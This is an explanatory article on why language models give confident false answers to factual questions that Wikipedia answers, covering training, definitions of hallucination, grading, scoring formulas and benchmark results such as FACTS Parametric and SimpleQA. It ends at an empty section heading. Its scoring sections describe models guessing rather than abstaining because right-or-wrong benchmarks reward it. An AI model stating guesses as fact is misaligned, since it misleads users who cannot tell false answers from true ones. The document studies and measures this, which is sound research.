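# Why language models give false answers to questions that Wikipedia answers

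## What a question answered from memory is, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them factual questions. Many of the answers are right, but some are specific, fluent and false, such as a wrong name, date or place stated with no more hesitation than a correct one. The usual word for a false answer like this is *hallucination*, though some computer scientists dislike it because it likens a software error to a disturbance of the human mind.

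A false answer is puzzling when Wikipedia has the right one. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public web text, almost certainly including Wikipedia, so missing information is not an obvious explanation. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of factual recall called FACTS Parametric. One of its public questions is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American detective series. The answer is Tommy Morgan, a session musician, and Wikipedia gives it both on his page and in the list of players on the page about the theme.

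I made up the following replies to that question as examples. "Tommy Morgan" is correct. "Charlie McCoy, the Nashville session player" is false but confident, and it is plausible because McCoy is a real harmonica player. "I don't know who played it" is an abstention, a reply that declines to answer. A reader who doesn't already know about Tommy Morgan cannot tell the correct reply from the false one.

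### How facts get into a model

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers take a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program calculates a penalty, or loss, from the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is −log *p*, which with natural logarithms is about 0.7 if *p* was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process on more text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model.

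A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. It predicts the words after "the harmonica solo is by" more accurately if its parameters somehow encode who played the solo. But the training loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so a wrong credit on a fan page changes the parameters in the same way as a right one in an encyclopedia.

After pretraining, a model continues whatever document it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the data used for one model's post-training, which includes instruction data (typically requests paired with suitable replies), reinforcement learning data and human preference data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds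 of reply more likely. Anthropic describes human trainers who review responses from its model Claude and reinforce the better ones over thousands of iterations. For factual questions, post-training matters most because it affects the form of the reply, including whether the model gives a name or says "I don't know".

When the finished model receives the harmonica question, it computes a probability for each possible first token. The software picks one, usually at random and roughly in proportion to the probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "Tommy" gets 40%, "Charlie" 25%, and the beginnings of other names most of the rest. Then about a quarter of the replies start with "Charlie", and "McCoy" is a likely continuation. The model doesn't look up the page on Tommy Morgan at any point. Models can reproduce some much-copied passages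 word for word, but they store no collection of pages and no index to one. A search of an index can return nothing, whereas generating text token by token always produces some reply, and that reply admits ignorance only if training has made such words a likely continuation of the question.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and closed-book

A prompt is the text that a model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains the question, perhaps with an instruction such as "answer briefly", but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts some worked examples before the question, such as three other trivia questions with their correct answers. The examples show the model what sort of reply should follow. They do not change the model's parameters, and they normally do not contain the answer to the final question.

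A model answers closed-book when it has no documents, search or other tools, however the prompt is worded. A chat assistant that receives a bare question and runs a web search has been given a zero-shot prompt, but its answer is not closed-book. Many recent models generate text for themselves, known as thinking, before the final answer, and this still counts as closed-book if they use no tools. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained parameters alone, and a zero-shot, closed-book question is the simplest way to test it.

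### Why the questions come from Wikipedia, and whether models have seen it

Cheng and colleagues required that Wikipedia explicitly support every answer in FACTS Parametric. They reasoned that Wikipedia's content is very common on the web and "widely assumed" to be a significant part of the training text of all large language models, so a wrong answer can provide evidence about recall. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made much the same assumption about most advanced models in *HalluLens*, another test with questions drawn from Wikipedia. Using Wikipedia is also practical because a human checker can open the page.

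We can only assume that the leading commercial models were trained on Wikipedia, because developers disclose less about their training data than they used to. Google reported training its language model BERT, in 2018, mostly on English Wikipedia, and OpenAI reported giving Wikipedia extra weight in the training mix for GPT-3 in 2020. Legislators have since tried to compel disclosure, with modest results. When a California law on training data took effect in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents, but neither company identified a specific dataset in them, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) pointed out. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports 80 such summaries and lists 46 models for which the lab could find none.

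The largest developers' summaries give little detail. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It also mentions "reference materials" but not Wikipedia. The Dublin group graded this summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic described only one individual dataset, also Common Crawl, for one of its 2026 models, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Google (2026) described the websites it had crawled for Gemini 3 Pro by sector, such as education, government and law.

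Even so, these models very likely trained on Wikipedia. Its pages are on the open web, where crawlers collect text, and they are long and well written, qualities that filters select for. Companies also pay for easier access to them. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia marks 25 years with new global tech partnerships* reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined Google as partners of Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service for Wikipedia's content, and that partners use the content in AI models and other products. These partnerships are evidence of demand but don't prove that any particular model trained on any particular page.

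The evidence that a model trained on Wikipedia is much stronger for Wikipedia as a whole than for a single page. OpenAI filters public datasets for quality, removes duplicates and tries to reduce personal information, and any of these steps could in principle remove a short biography of a minor musician. Pages also change after they are crawled. A public list of training datasets doesn't by itself show whether a given page was included. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the sources for Apertus 1.5, a model with open training data. The large text datasets on the list do not include a separate copy of Wikipedia, and the institute's policy rules out datasets with share-alike licences, which Wikipedia uses. Any Wikipedia text Apertus trained on probably came from general web crawls, and someone would have to search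 those crawls to confirm that they contained a given page.

A model can also be trained on a page and retain nothing usable from it. The Swiss developers deliberately caused this for long passages, to prevent copying. They excluded an average of one token in 50 from the pretraining loss, so the model gets no correction at those points, which interrupts word-for-word memorisation of longer runs. A model trained this way can still learn facts. But if the excluded token is "Morgan" in the one sentence that credits him, the model doesn't learn his surname from that sentence.

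For most models, scale is probably the more important reason. English Wikipedia has a few billion words, which is under a thousandth of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens unless the developers repeat it, and the harmonica credit takes up only a line or two. Each pass over that line shifts the parameters a little, but so does every other line in the corpus. Thousands of pages state the capital of France, so training shifts the parameters toward that fact thousands of times, but it may do so only a handful of times for a session musician's credit.

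### Which false answers count

Several kinds of error look like hallucinations but have other causes. If a fan site in the training data credits a harmonica solo to the wrong player and a model repeats the credit, the answer is false but consistent with the training text. Bang and colleagues argue that TruthfulQA, a widely used test, mostly catches errors of this kind, in which a model repeats falsehoods that people believe and write down.

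Outdated information was once correct. Morgan died in June 2022, and a model trained only on text from before that date would describe him as living. If a user pastes in the page about the theme and the model still names McCoy, it has contradicted a supplied document, which is a failure to use the prompt rather than a failure of recall. Some questions have more than one right answer. Wikipedia lists two guitarists on the Rockford Files theme, Dan Ferguson and Stephen Geyer, so a test that accepted only Ferguson would mark a correct reply as false. Cheng and colleagues tried to keep such cases out of FACTS Parametric by allowing only questions that have a single answer and that either concern an unchanging fact or specify a date.

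Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, partly because the word's meaning has changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. It later came to cover fluent text that is wrong about the world. The paper gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination by the summarisation researchers' standard, even though it counts as true in general question answering.

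Researchers disagree about whether to judge closed-book answers against the world or against the training text. Bang and colleagues favour the training text, defining hallucination as output inconsistent with the pretraining text or the prompt, and reserve *factuality* for correctness against an outside source. On their definition, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training text has not hallucinated, and a hallucinated statement can turn out to be true. They separate the two problems because each needs a different remedy. Teaching a model to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying documents does. They also point out that what is true changes and is sometimes controversial, while a given model's training text is fixed.

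Checking an answer against the training text is difficult because hardly anyone outside the developing company can consult it, and its trillions of tokens of web pages contradict one another on many points. Bang and colleagues themselves have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. A user who receives a wrong name is also no better off because a web page contained the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues make this choice explicit in their definition. An evaluator fixes a reference *W*, the state of affairs that counts as true, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function *T* labels each claim in a reply as true, false or unknown. The reply *y* to a prompt *x* is a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in it. Claims labelled unknown do not count against the model. In their closed-book example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel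 Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami and adds a true remark about the themes of his novels. The prize went to Jon Fosse, so the reply is a hallucination, even though the model had no access to *W* when it answered. In these terms, Bang and colleagues chose the training text as *W*.

From here on, a hallucination is a specific false statement presented as fact, and *W* is the world, which we usually check using Wikipedia. An abstention is not a hallucination, because it makes no claim about who played the harmonica. Falsehoods copied from the training text do count, because a reader cannot tell from the reply alone where a wrong name came from. For questions like the harmonica one, the rival definitions will mostly classify answers the same way. They differ only when another training document contains the false name or when the right answer was not in the training text.

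### Three questions to keep apart

A false answer such as "Charlie McCoy" raises three questions, each with its own kind of evidence. The first is whether the fact was in the training text, which researchers can settle only by searching that text, where they have access to it. The second is whether the model stored the fact and can recall it. Training may have left no trace of the fact, or it may have left one that the original wording on Morgan's page would bring out but an ordinary question does not. The third is whether the model signals when it cannot recall a fact, by abstaining or at least by expressing low confidence. A model that reliably abstained when recall failed could avoid hallucination altogether, even if it had stored very little. Storing nearly all of Wikipedia would not prevent hallucination in a model that supplied a name every time recall failed.

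## How answers are graded and scored

In a test of factual recall, a grader compares a model's reply to each question with a reference answer and labels the reply. The test's scores are counts of those labels. The grader is usually a second language model, because there are too many replies for people to read. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) graded more than four million replies from 13 models on WikiProfile, a test made from Wikipedia pages.

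### From reply to label

Many graders use some version of the instructions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wrote for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. They define three labels:

- *Correct*: the reply contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
- *Incorrect*: the reply contradicts the reference answer at any point, even tentatively.
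- *Not attempted*: the reply leaves out some or all of the reference answer but does not contradict it.

For the harmonica question, "Tommy Morgan" is graded as correct, "Charlie McCoy" as incorrect, and "I don't know who played it" as not attempted. "A session musician" also counts as not attempted, because it is true of Morgan but doesn't name him. "Probably Charlie McCoy, but I'm not sure" is incorrect, though it isn't quite a hallucination in the sense used here because it doesn't present the name as fact. Counts of incorrect answers therefore include some guesses that the model said it was unsure about.

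Cheng and colleagues adopted this scheme for FACTS Parametric and added a fourth label, *unknown*, for when the grader cannot determine whether the reply matches the reference answer. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels each reply three times and the score is the average, so a reply can count as two-thirds correct.

Small differences in the grader's instructions can change an answer's label. One SimpleQA question asks for the exact date a Carrie Underwood album went gold, and the reference answer is October 23, 2018. Under Wei and colleagues' definitions, "October 2018" is *not attempted*. The grader prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists both incomplete answers and answers that add a false claim under *incorrect*. A reply that named Tommy Morgan but got his birthplace wrong would therefore be *incorrect* under that prompt and *correct* under Wei and colleagues' definitions. Calderon and colleagues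 use a separate label, *partially*, for answers that are right but more or less specific than the reference answer. They leave these out of the score, along with unattempted replies and replies the grader cannot verify.

### How reliable the labels are

A label can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong or because the grader misjudged the reply. Wei and colleagues checked for both by having a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions on which two others had already agreed. The grader marked 56 of the new answers incorrect. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were right and 13 were the annotator's mistakes. The other 28 came from faulty questions. Some were ambiguous, some had two right answers, and some had answers on which reputable sources disagreed. For example, Wikipedia and History.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.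 The researchers estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, so even a model with perfect knowledge might score only about 97%. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions, citing incorrect reference answers among other problems, and revised the grader's instructions.

The evidence on graders' accuracy is encouraging but fairly limited. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the grader on two, though they noted that this was not a formal study. Calderon and colleagues found that a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one built on GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. In most of the roughly 75 disagreements, the Gemini grader had chosen *partially* or *other* and the GPT-5 grader had given a definite verdict. When the researchers read through disagreements, they usually preferred the Gemini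 grader's label, as they expected, because they had tuned the instructions for it. However, agreement between two models cannot reveal replies that both mislabelled. The same limit applies to Cheng and colleagues' check, in which a panel of three different models ranked the tested models in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Grading errors that all go in one direction are more worrying than occasional random ones. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, reports that the original grader too often marked irrelevant replies, garbled replies, and unjustified refusals as *not attempted*. This makes a model look more cautious than it is. The paper also reports that the grader had trouble with numeric ranges and hedged replies.

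For short names and dates, a grader probably mislabels about one or two replies in a hundred. That error rate is far too small to explain a ten-point gap between models, but it could account for part of an abstention share of 1% or 2%. How researchers run a model can matter more than how they grade it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the thinking version of GPT-5 mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 mini on the same questions through an outside service with default settings, and it abstained on 63.2%.

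### The measures

Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong answers and *A* the number of abstentions, so the total number of questions is *N* = *C* + *W* + *A*. The common measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C* / *N* | correct answers among all questions |
| Abstention share | *A* / *N* | questions the model declined |
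| Wrong-answer share | *W* / *N* | false answers among all questions |
| Attempted accuracy | *C* / (*C* + *W*) | correct answers among those the model tried |
| F1 | 2*C* / (*N* + *C* + *W*) | harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy |
| Hallucination rate | *W* / (*W* + *A*) | false answers among questions not answered correctly |

The harmonic mean of two numbers *a* and *b* is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which stays close to the smaller number. F1 uses it because each of its components is easy to inflate alone. For example, a model that answered only its highest-confidence question, and got it right, would have an attempted accuracy of 100%.

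Papers use these names inconsistently, so a figure is hard to interpret without its formula. Cheng and colleagues call the abstention share the "hedging rate". OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the wrong-answer share. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), accuracy includes correct abstentions, and the hallucination rate is the share of cases in which a model answered when it should have abstained. In one of its tests, abstaining is the right response to all 100 questions, so a model that answered every question would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even if many of its answers were true.

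### Four models, six scores

Cheng and colleagues published accuracy and abstention figures for 15 models on FACTS Parametric in late 2025. For four of those models, the table shows the wrong-answer share and hallucination rate calculated from these figures. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention share | Wrong-answer share | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
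| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 94 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 49.6 | 24.2 | 20 |

The wrong-answer share is 100% minus accuracy and the abstention rate. This counts *unknown* labels as wrong answers, but the published attempted accuracies imply that these labels make up at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

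Gemini 3 Pro is by far the most accurate of the four models, but its hallucination rate is 94%. Across the whole test, it failed to give the right answer to 23.6% of questions and gave a false one to 22.2%, so it almost never abstained on the questions it missed. Its wrong-answer share is still lower than that of o3 or GPT-5. The wrong-answer share measures how often a user can expect a false answer. The hallucination rate is closer to measuring whether a model signals that recall has failed, but it compares models on different sets of questions. It covers only the hardest quarter of the test for Gemini 3 Pro and 84% of the test for GPT-5 mini.

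GPT-5 mini has the lowest share of wrong answers and the lowest hallucination rate, but it answers only 16% of the questions correctly. When it answers, it is wrong about half the time.

Whether o3 or GPT-5 scores higher depends on the measure. o3 leads on accuracy by 1.3 points, which is within the published margin of error of about two points on each figure. GPT-5 leads on F1. It abstained about seven times as often as o3 and gave false answers to ten fewer questions in every hundred. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would show the two as roughly equal.

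### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. An abstention earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of guessing a birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

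F1 reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If a model turns one abstention into a guess with probability *p* of being right, the numerator of F1 rises by 2*p* on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 goes up if *p* is more than half its current value. GPT-5 has an F1 of 59.7, so any guess with a better than 30% chance of being right would raise its score on average. For GPT-5 mini the threshold is about 12%, so F1 rewards the weaker model for less likely guesses. Wei and colleagues acknowledged a loophole of this kind in their own measure and credited Adam Kalai with pointing it out.

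The usual fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty *L*, a guess that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). A test designer who wants models to answer only when *p* exceeds a threshold *t* should therefore set *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Giving a credit of *t* for each abstention, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive on a different scale.

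A model's total score is its accuracy minus *L* times its wrong-answer share. Rescoring the four models gives:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 15.9 | −66.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 24.7 | −37.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | −0.4 | −33.2 |

A penalty of about 0.13 is enough to put GPT-5 ahead of o3. GPT-5 mini overtakes GPT-5 when the penalty reaches about 2.7. At a penalty of 3, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat every model here except Gemini 3 Pro.

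Nobody told these models about a penalty, so the rescoring shows how their usual answers would score under different rules. A model told about the rules might have abstained more. The exact penalty also matters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the 2026 *Nature* article, prints "penalty 2" beside the 75% threshold, although its own formula gives 3. The *Nature* article has the correct figure. At a penalty of 2, GPT-5 would still be ahead of GPT-5 mini, with a score of −6.3 against −16.8.

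### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues point out that examinees can read the rule before they start, whereas tests of language models have mostly applied penalties afterwards, without telling the model. They propose adding the rule to each question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. In *Nature* they call this an open rubric. The threshold can also be zero, in which case the model is instructed to make its best guess.

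One reason to state the penalty for wrong answers is fairness between developers. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. Developers have no objective way to agree on one penalty, and if it is hidden, a high penalty favours models that abstain often while a low one favours models that rarely abstain. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

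They also want the rule added to the tests that developers already compete on, because they expect developers to ignore new tests of hallucination. They examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an abstention could still score below a hallucination.

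These ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for prominence, and most test mathematics, reasoning or programming rather than recall. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar complaint and names eight widely cited benchmarks that grade answers as either right or wrong. All eight are among these ten, so its list adds little independent evidence.

Kalai and colleagues also tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent, and otherwise abstains. They applied this method to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA. Accuracy fell for every model, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. But the penalised scores imply that wrong answers fell by more, from about 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44%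 to 14% for GPT-5. A developer would therefore adopt the method for all four models if wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, but reject it if only accuracy counted.

When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method raised scores at every penalty level the researchers tried, including zero. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so at that level the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. The small gain in accuracy there, from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, comes from that choice rather than from greater caution.

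Stating the grading rule can also change which model looks more accurate. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly, while o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that rarely abstains, answered 20.6% correctly. With an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5 mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5 mini had evidently abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly, but guessing also raised its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%.

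Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chat assistant something. A test without a stated threshold is closer to ordinary use, and a model that behaves well when given a threshold may not do so without one. They also describe the division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple. These categories don't account for useful partial answers or for guesses that the model labels as guesses.

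### Whether scoring keeps hallucination alive

The preprint makes the stronger claim that language models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing. For the part about evaluation to be true, benchmarks must reward guessing, developers must choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and those choices must produce models that guess more than they otherwise would.

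The arithmetic and the survey establish the first link for prominent benchmarks. The second has reasonable support, since Google and OpenAI have both published results on many of the surveyed benchmarks when presenting new models, and companies presumably try to improve the numbers they advertise. In the consistency experiment, at least one method for reducing false answers also scored poorly on accuracy.

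Neither paper tests whether the scoring rule changes how often models answer falsely. A direct test would train and select models identically except for the scoring rule, then compare their rates of false answers. The nearest evidence comes from training rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes an effect of scoring rules plausible. But a training reward changes a model's parameters directly, whereas a leaderboard can change them only through developers' decisions, and none of these studies measured how much those decisions depend on leaderboards.

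OpenAI's summary of the research is more cautious than the preprint. It says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but do encourage guessing.

Differences between models also suggest that developers can resist the pressure to guess. When Wei and colleagues ran SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of the questions unattempted and GPT-4o left 1%. On FACTS Parametric, o4-mini abstained on 10.5% of the questions and GPT-5 mini on 67.6%, though both are small OpenAI models released in the same year. All of these developers worked in a field dominated by accuracy leaderboards. Right-or-wrong scoring may lower the scores of cautious models, but some developers have released such models anyway.

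Incentives also can't work unless a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the four models generally abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. Yet without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. They answered too often even though they were told the penalty for errors. Better scoring might lead developers to train away this overconfidence, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

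*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives scoring a smaller role. It argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which scoring then amplifies. OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable because, it says, a model can always abstain. The dispute is partly about what a model must do to be useful. A developer could easily build a model that declines every question, but it is much harder to build one that answers most questions and abstains on exactly those it would get wrong. Changing the scoring rule would reward a model that can do this, but would not give a model that ability.

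## Tests with short questions backed by Wikipedia

Eight of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested on FACTS Parametric in late 2025 gave false answers to about 40% or more of the questions. These models are almost certainly wrong less often in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that several other models had failed. Most tests of recall select for difficulty in some way, since questions that every model can answer don't help to compare them. Readers therefore need to know how the questions were chosen to interpret an error rate.

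### FACTS Parametric

Cheng and colleagues started with questions of interest to many users. Such questions tend to be about popular subjects, which are easier, so the researchers picked the ones on the least common topics. Many of the chosen questions read like search queries. One is "kevin abstract hometown", about a rapper from Corpus Christi, Texas, and another asks for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene.

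The questions then passed through four filters:

1. A language model removed questions that lacked a short, single, stable answer.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, proposed an answer to each remaining question. The researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer.
3. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered the questions without search. The researchers dropped every question that any of the five got right.
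4. Three human annotators checked each question and answer against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. If they found none, the question was out.

This left 2,104 questions, half of them public and half private.

The third filter probably raises error rates a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 questions reach it and that at least one open-weight model answers 800 of them correctly. A commercial model that never abstains might get 95% of those 800 right and 55% of the other 200. That makes 870 correct answers out of 1,000, or an error rate of 13%. But the filter removes the 800 easier questions, so the published error rate is 45%. Estimating the filter's effect on the real test would require knowing how many questions it removed and how the commercial models would have done on them.

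The researchers filtered the questions with open-weight models so that the filter would not disadvantage any of the commercial models they planned to test. The five open-weight models each failed every question in the set during filtering, so their scores on it would start close to zero.

The previous section gave results for Gemini 3 Pro, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The table shows the other 11 models, with the wrong-answer share calculated the same way. All figures are percentages.

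| Model | Accuracy | Abstention share | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 7.9 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 45.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 29.9 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 5.1 | 64.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 10.5 | 69.1 |
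| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3 | 45.1 | 34.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 14.4 | 69.9 |

Across all 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.7% to 76.4%, and the share of questions a model declined to answer ranged from 1.4% to 67.6%. The two varied fairly independently. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 mini both answered about 16% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 Fast gave false answers to 70% and GPT-5 mini to 16%, almost entirely because GPT-5 mini declined to answer far more often.

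Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 and gave more false answers. Claude 4.5 Opus was slightly less accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, it abstained half as often, and its share of wrong answers was 55%, up from 37% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

Google's researchers built this test and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose the answers and grade the replies, which could favour Google's models. Gemini models took the top two places. The grading setup is unlikely to explain their whole lead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first on OpenAI's SimpleQA when Haas and colleagues, also at Google, graded the answers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

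### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA is also difficult by design, because Wei and colleagues had its question writers look for facts that GPT-4 got wrong. Each question has at least two web sources, supplied by different people. The sources need not include Wikipedia, but established encyclopedias are among the most common ones in SimpleQA Verified, a version produced by Haas and colleagues.

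Haas and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions, mostly to remove repetition and balance the mix rather than to fix wrong answers. They cut 1,662 questions because they shared a source with another question or closely resembled one. The original set had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, for example. They cut another 637 to balance topics and types of answer, since a third of the original questions asked for a date. They cut 145 because the questions were ambiguous or reliable sources disagreed.

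Another 809 questions were removed because they relied on websites whose publishers restrict how AI developers use their pages. Some of SimpleQA's more obscure facts appear on only a few websites. If a developer left those sites out of its training text, a wrong answer counted in the older scores may mean that the text lacked the fact, rather than that the model failed to recall it. FACTS Parametric has less of this problem because Wikipedia supports every answer.

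Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats numbers. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. The original grader marked 2,111,532 as incorrect. The revised reference answers give an acceptable range of about 5% either way for very large quantities, about 1% for medium-sized ones and zero for small counts. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on the same questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

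The last step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 again, by nearly three points to 55.6. To leave room for future models to improve, the researchers removed 73 questions, 7% of the total, that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself had not changed; its score fell because the test had lost its easiest questions. The FACTS filter probably has the same effect on a larger scale.

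The table gives results from September 2025 for seven of the 13 models tested and, for comparison, how often each model abstained on FACTS Parametric. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention share | Wrong-answer share | Abstention share on FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 1.1 | 43.6 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 47.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 5.4 | 43.7 | 13.3 |
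| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 0.7 | 59.5 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 3.5 | 73.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 59.6 | 23.1 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.5 | 66.1 | 21.4 | 45.1 |

Later models score higher. Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 71% of the questions in the original SimpleQA when told that mistakes carried no penalty.

How often a model abstains depends partly on the test. Every OpenAI model in the table abstained more often on FACTS Parametric than on SimpleQA Verified, while Claude 4 Sonnet abstained much less often on FACTS Parametric. The style of the questions may explain this, since SimpleQA's questions are full sentences and many FACTS questions are fragments. But the two teams also used different graders and perhaps different settings.

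Models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when Haas and colleagues let them use tools such as search. The models could evidently process the questions and identify the answers in what they found. Their errors without tools come from having to produce the fact from memory.

### Fresh questions, and how familiar the subject is

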